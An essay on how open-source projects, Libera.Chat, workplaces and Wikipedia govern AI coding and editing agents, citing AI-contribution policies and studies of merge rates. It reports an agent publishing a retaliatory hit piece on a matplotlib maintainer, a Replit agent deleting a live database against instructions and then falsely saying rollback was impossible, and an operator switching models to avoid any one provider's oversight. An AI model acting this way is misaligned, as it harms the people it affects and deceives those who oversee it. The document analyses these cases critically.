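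The website Amplifying counts pull requests that carry the mark of a coding agent. Its averages for six agents between 11 May and 31 October 2026 total about 142,000 per weekday, almost 94,000 of them from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of the figures are estimates, and the count omits agents that leave no mark. Many of these requests probably never went to strangers, because developers also use agents in their own repositories.

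Automated tests often fail to filter out low-effort contributions made with AI. Many projects use continuous integration (CI) to run a set of tests on each pull request (PR). In April 2026 the developers of the website of OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers edit, were discussing how to handle zero-effort pull requests made with AI. Paul Norman, one of the developers, had planned to suggest stricter treatment of requests that failed the tests, but changed his mind after looking at the data. "Most AI PRs pass CI", wrote Norman (2026) in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* He also doubted that a written policy would help, since the people submitting these requests were unlikely to read it. Tests can't establish whether a project wants a change or whether anybody will be able to maintain it, so a person still has to decide.

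### What projects allow

Policies on AI contributions are very new. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) collected 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and 36 additional well-known projects and organisations. It also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half of them.

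Most policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or understanding the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents remain "largely forbidden", but explicit bans are uncommon. Bans on autonomous agents make up 13.8% of the 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI work that they counted, or about 26 bans in 281 policies. The conclusion is still roughly right, because a rule that a person must understand and check the code also excludes an agent working alone. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, contains both kinds of rule. It allows code that an agent wrote if a person has checked it, can explain it and submits it.

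Some projects treat scripts and agents differently. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, bars contributions from agents because they act without human approval. Its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* exempts the organisation's own "non-agentic" automated workflows, which can still open pull requests and post comments.

Other countermeasures resemble Wikipedia's, with the same weaknesses:

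- Kilo Code, a coding tool, generally limits contributors to three open pull requests at a time. This protects reviewers much as Wikipedia's customary speed limit does.
- The testing tool Vitest labels suspicious requests "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.
- The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells autonomous agents to stop and to update their memory so that they leave the project alone. Like Wikipedia's "nobots" tag, this works only on programs that obey it.

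Rust's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the programming language's main repository, comes closest to combining the two systems. A bot that uses a language model to comment on other people's code needs a maintainer's approval once, after which it may post freely. It must have its own clearly marked account, which any user can block. A contributor submitting model-written code must first find a reviewer willing to read it, and the change must be well tested and extremely unlikely to break the language's safety guarantees.

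Rust can judge each piece of code as it comes because code already has to wait for a reviewer. But a review bot's comments appear as soon as it posts them, so a maintainer has to judge the bot beforehand, as Wikipedia does with its bots.

Rust also has a limit that Wikipedia's bot policy lacks. If models created more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window, the project stops merging new model-created ones for at least ten days, until the share drops below half. The limit addresses the risk that maintainers might gradually lose their own understanding of the code, which checks of individual changes would not reveal. The policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It is meant to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them.

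Gao and colleagues think rules like these are too scattered. They audited 50 repositories and found that none had a project-wide arrangement covering what contributors must prepare, who verifies it and who decides. This is consistent with the 281 policies, because a paragraph on AI in a contribution guide would count as a policy but not as such an arrangement. They propose keeping a file in the repository that states which parts of the code are risky and what evidence a change to each part requires. The contributor's agent prepares the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and the maintainer still decides.

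In a test with 15 reviewers, those using the new materials identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without them. This shows that the materials make a contribution's status easier to read, but not that maintainers would merge better code. An agent that prepares plausible evidence for a bad change could make the reviewer's job harder.

### How often maintainers accept agents' work

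Acceptance rates depend heavily on what researchers compare. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), maintainers merged about 85% of people's pull requests but at most 68.2% of agents' in any of the four periods studied. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) seems to show the opposite for code that sets up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents that did not disclose themselves and 78.9% of people's.

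The advantage reverses within the same repository, where the undisclosed agents did 4 percentage points worse than people. They evidently did much of their work in repositories that merge nearly everything. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar result by Watanabe and colleagues, in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same people's other pull requests in the same projects. Agents therefore seem to do somewhat worse than people under the same conditions, though the gap may be small.

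Maintainers also tend to accept more work from agents whose pull requests they have merged before. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code. Maintainers accepted 37% of these fixes from agents new to the repository, 51% from agents with one to four pull requests already merged there, and 70% from agents with 20 or more. The figures are consistent with two explanations. Maintainers may be learning which agents to trust, as reviewers do during a Wikipedia trial, or some maintainers may accept more of everything, so that agents build up long records in their repositories.

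Maintainers' approval protects a repository only if they check the code, and it is also unclear how closely they do. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by agents and found no visible exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a reviewer had stepped in on only one of 167. Some of these maintainers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add. Others were probably merging the work of their own agents, which made them both contributor and maintainer.

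### The matplotlib dispute

Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The account belonged to an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, as did TomWikiAssist. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request in February 2026, and the agent retaliated.

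Shambaugh gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a person in the loop for new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the task and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent making the change, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it, and that would not happen if an agent did the work.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, in which the agent wrote that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. The agent later published an apology. The maintainers concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to merge, whoever had submitted it.

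The gate kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, but it covers only code. Comments on a pull request appear immediately, and the project had no control over the agent's blog. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* bars agents from commenting as well as from submitting code, but maintainers can enforce the ban on comments only after a comment has appeared.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the operator's messages to it were mostly a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to edit the file. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent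 that defamed an open source developer*, the operator offered an apology if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh, but had let the agent run for six days after the post.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. In favour of autonomy, he points out that the post appeared during 59 hours of continuous activity and that the agent produced its long posts faster than a person could. Against this, the operator is anonymous, and nobody has logs of what the agent did outside GitHub. This is one man's estimate, and he was the post's target, but he gives the evidence on each side and says the answer makes little difference to the harm.

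The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent had done. Sending complaints through the company that supplies the model would therefore work badly here.

### Chat networks

Libera.Chat, a network of text chat channels, has no equivalent of a pull request. A message reaches everyone in the channel at once, and nobody can revert it. Channel operators can remove a participant, but the most useful control is over who can join.

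Chat networks have welcomed bots for years under an informal etiquette. Libera.Chat at first extended this to language models, provided that people knew when they were dealing with one and that a channel's operators agreed to any interactive bot whose owner did not run the channel. In May 2026 a staff meeting voted unanimously to replace these guidelines with stricter rules. The full text, published in *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026), begins with rules for all bots that are similar to Wikipedia's. Bots must be clearly labelled, somebody responsible must be reachable on the network, and a bot may not be its own administrator.

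Bots that use language models have further obligations. The bot's administrator, or someone who has agreed to stand in, must accompany it in every channel it joins. Channels count as having refused language models unless their operators say otherwise. Anyone who wants to bring such a bot in must ask, and may not have a language model write the request. That last rule protects the operators, since an agent could otherwise send a polite, well-argued request to every channel on the network.

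Libera.Chat's ban on software that can "wander", reaffirmed at the July 2026 meeting, applies even to software that has never joined a channel uninvited, because staff assume that a model may do anything its harness allows. Wikipedia, by contrast, judges a bot by its approved task and its edits.

This applies even to careful operators because Libera.Chat's staff can't inspect their computers, and even a careful set-up may not last. Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* says staff cannot be confident that a model able to alter its own configuration will stay within the rules. MJ Rathbun's editable personality file is a good example of this risk. Scripts that roam the network are also a problem, but their operators may ask staff for permission. Staff can know what they are approving because a script's behaviour stays as its author left it.

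The other reason is privacy. The operator of a language model may be sending everything the model reads to an outside company, and staff have no way to check. The network therefore treats any processing of a channel by a language model as public logging, which requires the consent of the people who run the channel. An agent that only reads can do harm in a chat channel, whereas on Wikipedia it just uses server time.

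A narrower program could comply with the rules, such as a bot that answers questions when somebody addresses it and whose harness has no command for joining channels. Since the July meeting, the network has also introduced a setting that lets a bot mark itself as a bot, and another that lets a channel shut out marked bots it has not invited. *New And Upcoming Features*, by a staff member called She, cautions that the mark does not identify who is responsible for the bot. The channel setting also does not block an agent whose operator leaves it unmarked. Staff plan to return to the rules on language models in January 2027.

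### Workplaces

In a company, the employer runs the agent and owns the systems it works on. Nobody has to file a request explaining to a suspicious host what the program will do, because the employer can withhold access. This removes most of the difficulties Wikipedia has with operators who hide or who ignore the rules, unless an employee brings in an agent without telling anyone.

Employers don't always use this power. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, although he could with Replit's rollback function.

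Lemkin's instruction existed only in the prompt, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that the limit would not depend on the model following instructions. The agent's false report about the rollback might have led a less persistent customer to give up on data that was still there. Anyone who needs to undo an agent's work should check the backups rather than rely on the agent's account.

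Lemkin was lucky that the damage was to a database with a saved copy. Emails and payments may be impossible to recall, so companies can add a safeguard, such as holding outgoing emails for an hour or having a person release payments above a certain amount. Most edits to internal documents don't need one, because the software keeps old versions.

Many companies now give agents their own identities instead of letting them work through an employee's login. In 2025, for instance, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which lists agents in a company's directory alongside its staff. With separate identities, the log shows whether the employee or the agent did something, the agent can have fewer permissions than the employee, and the company can switch off the agent without locking anybody out. Wikipedia has long required a separate account for each bot for much the same reasons.

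Giving an agent its own identity doesn't make it safe for other people. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking but did not protect Shambaugh.

A workplace has no community that can refuse an agent. Any Wikipedia editor may revert a bot or ask for a block, but an employee who objects to an agent usually has to persuade a manager, and a customer may not know that the agent exists. Employers have good reason to prevent accidents like Lemkin's, which hurt the company itself. They have less reason to prevent harm to customers or staff, and a log that only the company can read is least satisfactory in those cases.

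### Which agents can a community govern?

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, approach the problem from economic theory. They propose that the people whom an agent affects should decide, at regular intervals, whether it may keep running. Supporters and opponents make contributions in a special currency, and each side's total support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions on that side. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 has a support of 36. Broad support therefore counts for more than wealth. If the supporters lead by a set margin, the agent receives a limited budget of computing power, which the hardware enforces, and it stops when the budget runs out. A separate safety limit caps the budget, and no amount of support can raise it.

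The scheme is a mathematical model that nobody has yet tried on a real agent, but its conditions for a governable agent are a useful test. The table gives Chandra and colleagues' ratings for an agent that maintains open-source software, and applies the same conditions to a chat bot and a company's agent.

| Condition | Open-source maintenance | Bot in a chat channel | Company's internal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
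| A definable group of people affected | Yes | Yes | Partly; customers may be affected too |
| Consequential but reversible effects | Yes | No | Partly |
| Effects that grow with computing power | Partly | Barely | Barely |
| Real disagreement about the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, but one party decides |
| Outcomes that others can verify | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Chandra and colleagues consider open-source maintenance a strong fit for the scheme. They consider personal assistants a poor fit because an assistant answers to one person, so there is no group to make decisions. An employer's agent is in a similar position, although they suggest a stripped-down version of the scheme as an internal checkpoint for AI laboratories.

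The ranking puts repositories ahead of chat networks and workplaces, broadly as the features of the host suggest. The two tests differ on computing power, which has no counterpart in Wikipedia's rules. Limiting computing power would restrain an agent that floods a project with pull requests. It would have done little to restrain MJ Rathbun, whose post of about 1,100 words about Shambaugh took very little computing power to produce, or to prevent the deletion of Lemkin's database, which took one command.

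The strong rating for open-source software also assumes that whoever runs the agent has accepted the scheme. Chandra and colleagues expect operators to do so where a regulator requires it or where the agent's users are also its owners, and they propose capping operators' liability in return. An anonymous person running an experiment on other people's projects would have no reason to join, so a project still needs its own way to control access by such agents.

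They would also treat a halt as a pause followed by a review, partly to keep opponents from abusing an instant stop. Wikipedia's administrators block first and hear appeals afterwards. Blocking first is better for an uninvited agent, because a mistaken block briefly delays its operator, while waiting for a review leaves volunteers with more to clean up.

Chandra and colleagues regard an agent's ability to manipulate the people who vote on it as the hardest problem. The matplotlib dispute came close to this. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog without reading the GitHub discussion. Their scheme would let only verified stakeholders vote, which would exclude many of these commenters, but matplotlib's users could have read the agent's post and believed it. In the actual dispute, a few maintainers who could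 see the proposed code made the decision, and the post did not change their minds.

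## Whether to govern an agent as a bot or as a contributor

Matplotlib's maintainers could read an agent's code before deciding whether to merge it. Most Wikipedia edits are published without prior review, so editors there have to decide in advance how to treat an agent. They could govern it as a bot, which needs approval for each task, or as a contributor, who can start at once and is judged by other editors on the results. They could also keep agents out, and since March 2026 English Wikipedia has nearly done that for article text.

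### What each choice involves

If editors govern an agent as a bot, its operator has to list a task for it, and limiting the agent to that task removes most of its generality. In return, reviewers know roughly what they are approving and can count the agent's mistakes.

New human editors can start work without submitting a list of planned edits. Other people revert their bad changes and explain why, and administrators eventually block editors who do not improve. Editors who do good work gain wider access. On English Wikipedia, for example, an account that is 30 days old and has made 500 edits can change some pages that are off limits to newer accounts. This system would suit an agent with an open-ended job, such as improving the coverage of Estonia.

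But the system relies on human limits that agents lack. Five hundred edits might take a volunteer several weeks of evenings, while a program running at the usual bot speed of 20 edits a minute could make them in 25 minutes. An editor with ten years of good work on an account has a lot to lose from a block, whereas an agent's operator can open another account within minutes. A newcomer who learns that a newspaper is unreliable will probably remember it, but an agent may lose the correction when its session ends. Other people's agents never receive the correction, even if they run on the same model and make the same mistake.

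Operators could make up for some of this by capping the agent's daily edits, letting its mistakes count against their own accounts, and adding each correction to its instructions, which it might then follow more consistently than a person would. But all of this takes a conscientious operator, and because contributors do not apply for permission, editors would have no chance to find out whether an agent has one.

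Exclusion spares volunteers these judgements. It also gives up useful work, and it affects only operators who obey it and agents that editors recognise.

### How English Wikipedia's rules developed

Wikipedia editors began drafting rules on language models soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One suggestion in 2023 was to put the models through bot approval. Wikipedia's bot policy gave some basis for this, since it covers automation that is "simply assisting human editors in their own work" as well as programs that run unattended. But the usual problem then was people pasting a chatbot's answers into articles by hand. The approval process examines a program with one operator and one task, so it did not fit a chatbot that thousands of people use for different purposes. Neither the suggestion nor a complete ban became a rule. The community thought a ban too harsh in 2023 because some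 editors found the models useful.

The rules that editors did adopt mostly concern text:

| Date | Change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Quick deletion of pages that a model wrote and nobody reviewed | Whole pages |
| 24 November 2025 | Guideline against using models to create articles from scratch | New articles |
| 20 March 2026 | Ban on using models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions | New and existing articles |
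| By 2 June 2026 | Guideline on presumptive removal | Past work of editors with a history of AI use |
| September 2026 | An edit filter for citations that may come from AI tools, and a warning for people who paste chatbot text | Edits as people make them |

The November guideline (date from Willison, 2025) was two sentences long. It acknowledged that models can be useful tools but ruled out using them to generate new articles from scratch. Editors could still have a model rewrite an existing article. Adair reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

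Ilyas Lebleu, the administrator who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the stronger version with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers find and repair machine-written text. Editors had long disagreed about language models, but Lebleu told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting, with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry". Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, published in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

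Some reports give the vote as 44–2, but 40–2 has better support. Quartz credits that count to 404 Media and The Verge, and Beutler Ink also gives it. The difference hardly matters, because Wikipedia settles such discussions by weighing arguments as well as counting votes, and four more supporters would not have changed the result.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed editors to have a model suggest refinements to their own writing and to adopt some of them after review, provided that the model added no content of its own. Editors could also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. Copies from the guideline's first week vary slightly. The version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits", which would seem to rule out having a model reorganise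 a paragraph.

Neither exception is much use to an agent working alone, because a model writes all its text and no person reviews its changes before it saves them. The ban covers only the English Wikipedia, since volunteers on each edition make their own editorial rules.

### Removing a contributor's work in bulk

By early June 2026, Wikipedia editors had also adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once editors establish that someone has a history of AI use, they may presume that a series of that person's contributions breaks the rules and revert the edits without reviewing them. They may also propose deleting any article that has no other significant contributor. If nobody removes the deletion notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the conditions and deletes the article.

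The conditions protect people who are still active and can defend their work. The guideline applies to editors who are blocked or have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days. A blocked editor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must not have an appeal pending. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that other editors have judged very likely to be model-written. Contributions from before ChatGPT's release are very unlikely to qualify.

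This rule is meant for contributors, since it depends on a person's record, but it would work well for agents. Volunteers would not have to check an agent's sourced passages one by one. The agent's operator would have little reason to complain, because the conditions leave time for an appeal and anyone may restore a passage after closely reviewing the text and its sources.

Whoever restores removed text takes responsibility for it and has to persuade others if they object. Restoring it may involve checking that the sources support it, deciding whether the article needs it, and fixing its tone or copyright problems. Read strictly, the March ban would still require that person to rewrite a model's sentences, because it has no exception for text that someone has only checked. In practice, the removal guideline seems mainly meant to ensure that a person has checked the text and will answer for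 it.

The software changes of September 2026 are aimed at people too. The paste warning appears in Wikipedia's visual editor, so an agent that edits through MediaWiki's API would never trigger it. As of early December 2026, editors do not appear to have amended the bot policy to address agents.

These rules give an agent no way to earn a place as a contributor, and one rule makes it harder. Contributors have to defend their edits on talk pages, but Wikipedia limits model-written comments in formal discussions. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, an online essay by carwilb, explains that editors may close a new topic if the person who opened it won't put the ideas in their own words. An agent's operator would therefore have to defend its edits.

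### Tagging AI involvement

In mid-2026 The Signpost's research column covered a proposed system for tagging AI involvement. Tagging is a middle option between banning model-assisted work and allowing it freely, because editors could accept the work and still know which work it was.

A useful tag would record what the model did, because correcting a comma, translating a paragraph, choosing a source and writing a claim need different amounts of checking. A single "AI" label would not distinguish them. The tag should also make edits easier to find, whereas the bot flag hides them.

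Someone who tags a model-written paragraph is admitting to breaking the March ban, so tags would mostly appear on copyedits and translations, which editors already allow. The tags could still be useful there, because after a year anyone could compare how often people reverted tagged and untagged translations. That would be better evidence about models than opinions in a discussion. For an agent doing approved work, the same comparison would serve as a track record, like a contributor's.

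### Four positions on agents

Editors who think the existing rules are enough have a good argument, since administrators blocked both TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind without needing a new category. However, the rules are much clearer about when to block an agent than about when to let one in. An operator with a good agent and an open-ended task can apply for approval, but the process has no sensible way to grant it, so relying on the existing rules in effect excludes such operators.

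The reassurance this position offers also depends on editors noticing agents. The editor who thought Wikipedia would treat an agent just like a person pretending to be one was also willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that would edit undetected, and called that the problem, according to The Wikipedian. Another participant described the technology as "an existential threat to the project today".

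Lebleu's concern is that an agent can work all day and all night. A volunteer who edits for two hours a day needs twelve days to match the hours an agent can work in one. Volunteers can't outlast it, either in editing or in arguing about the edits. But this is an argument for limiting agents, which doesn't require excluding them. An agent that may make only 50 edits a day, and may not reply on talk pages, is no harder to keep up with than an active person. Lebleu's argument is stronger against undeclared agents, because editors can't single them out for a limit, and a low limit on every new account would also stop enthusiastic newcomers.

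Bryan Jacobs, TomWikiAssist's operator, called the ban an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo. His best argument is one the agent made in its own blog post, that editors hardly discussed the edits. The agent made few edits, cited sources, and admitted it was an AI agent when a volunteer asked. If a person had written the same articles, other editors would probably have corrected them and explained the rules before considering a block.

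Wikipedia's essay on large language models offers a better answer than Gizmodo does. It describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. Jacobs had put very little effort into checking the agent's work, and editors later had to replace its article on Long Bets with a redirect to another page. Gizmodo's answer is that Wikipedia's editors should decide what the encyclopedia is missing, "not just some guy with an AI agent". That reply is weak because anyone may start an article on Wikipedia without asking.

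Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He said that newer models make up fewer facts but that the problem remains "very, very bad". He was giving his own view, since volunteers make Wikipedia's rules.

Models have improved since June and will presumably keep improving, so an argument based on reliability gets weaker with time. It still matters because Wikipedia can't choose which model an operator uses. A hobbyist may run an old, nearly free model, or a good one with careless instructions. A general permission for agents would have to be safe even when operators like these use it.

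Wales also suggested that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Models already have some success at a similar job. Carwilb describes a test in which GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, reported 56 possible errors in a month of daily featured articles, which Wikipedia displays on its main page as examples of its best work. That is nearly two per article. Some may have been false alarms, but a person can look up an alleged error without trusting the model. An agent that only sends alerts needs neither a bot's approval to edit articles nor a contributor's freedom, and it can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as its alerts are quick to check.

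### An agent as good as a careful editor

Suppose an agent is so reliable that experienced editors cannot tell its edits from those of a careful colleague. It opens every source it cites and, like the colleague, makes a mistake in one edit out of 100. Its operator has a Wikipedia account and answers messages, and the agent makes no more than 50 edits a day. Is there still a reason to exclude it?

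The demand on reviewers' time does not seem to be a reason to treat the agent differently from a human contributor. The agent makes 18,250 edits a year and about 180 mistakes, while a careful person who makes 3,000 edits a year makes about 30. But the agent also makes six times as many good edits. If Wikipedia would be glad to have six more careful editors, it is hard to see why it should object to the agent's mistakes but not theirs.

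Many human editors also eventually check other people's work. The agent could do that too, and if its judgement is as good as a careful editor's, it might save reviewers more time than they spend checking its edits. Volunteers would first have to run a long trial to establish that it is that good. The effort involved justifies a slow start but not a permanent ban.

The second worry is about many agents making the same mistakes, and the quality of a single agent's edits has no bearing on it. Wikipedia relies on different people reading the same page. Suppose that each reader has a 10% chance of missing a certain error. If three people read the page independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the readers are three copies of one model, they may all miss it for the same reason. Let c be the chance that the copies behave like a single reader, q the chance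 that one reader misses the error, and k the number of readers. Then the chance that the error survives is

cq + (1 − c)qᵏ

Suppose each of three readers has a 10% chance (q) of missing an error. If the readers are independent, the error gets past all three 0.1% of the time. If they act as a single reader in 10% of cases (c = 0.1), the figure rises to 1.1%, eleven times as high, and if c is 0.5, it rises to about 5%. Testing a single agent would not reveal this, because each copy on its own is as careful as a good editor.

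Ten accounts that agree on a talk page look like a consensus, but if they all run on one model, they may have contributed one opinion between them. People share blind spots too, since many editors read the same newspapers and come from the same few countries. The overlap is probably much smaller among people, though nobody seems to have measured it for either group on Wikipedia. If agents running on the same model do share far more blind spots than people do, Wikipedia should limit how much of its editing comes from any one model, much as Rust caps model-created pull requests, and leave agents' opinions out of discussions. Neither measure requires excluding any good agent, but both would be hard to enforce without knowing which model is behind each account.

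The remaining issue is human authorship. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans", the editor Barkeep49 told Adair, while accepting that language models have their uses. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, thinks the March guideline is not strict enough. People who want human authorship on principle would object to an agent's edits even if the edits were good.

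The comparison with a marathon is not quite fair, because an encyclopedia exists for its readers. A reader who wants to know when a Finnish town got its railway station needs the right date and a source, and does not obviously gain from a person having typed them. A better reason to care who writes Wikipedia is that people become good editors by editing. If agents take all the easy work, fewer newcomers will learn to do the difficult work or to check the agents. Matplotlib's maintainer set aside a simple task for beginners for much the same reason.

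Another reason is that developers train language models on Wikipedia, and AI services rely on it to answer questions. If models also wrote it, a model's mistake could enter an article and reach later models as a fact from Wikipedia. Text that people have written from other sources gives everyone, including the companies that build models, something independent to check against. This argument is weaker in the thought experiment, where the agent opens its sources and makes no more mistakes than a person. It still applies, though, because other models are more likely to share the agent's mistakes than a person's.

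These reasons apply much more to prose than to repairs. Replacing a dead link does not express anybody's judgement about Estonia, and few people would learn much from doing it repeatedly. There seems to be no good reason to keep the imaginary agent from such work, which it could do as an approved bot. For prose, a community of volunteers may reasonably decide to write its own encyclopedia even if a machine could write one just as well. The March guideline instead bases the ban on the claim that model-written text often violates Wikipedia's content policies. That claim is about how models perform, so editors who would want to keep the ban even if it stopped being true should add their other reasons to the guideline.
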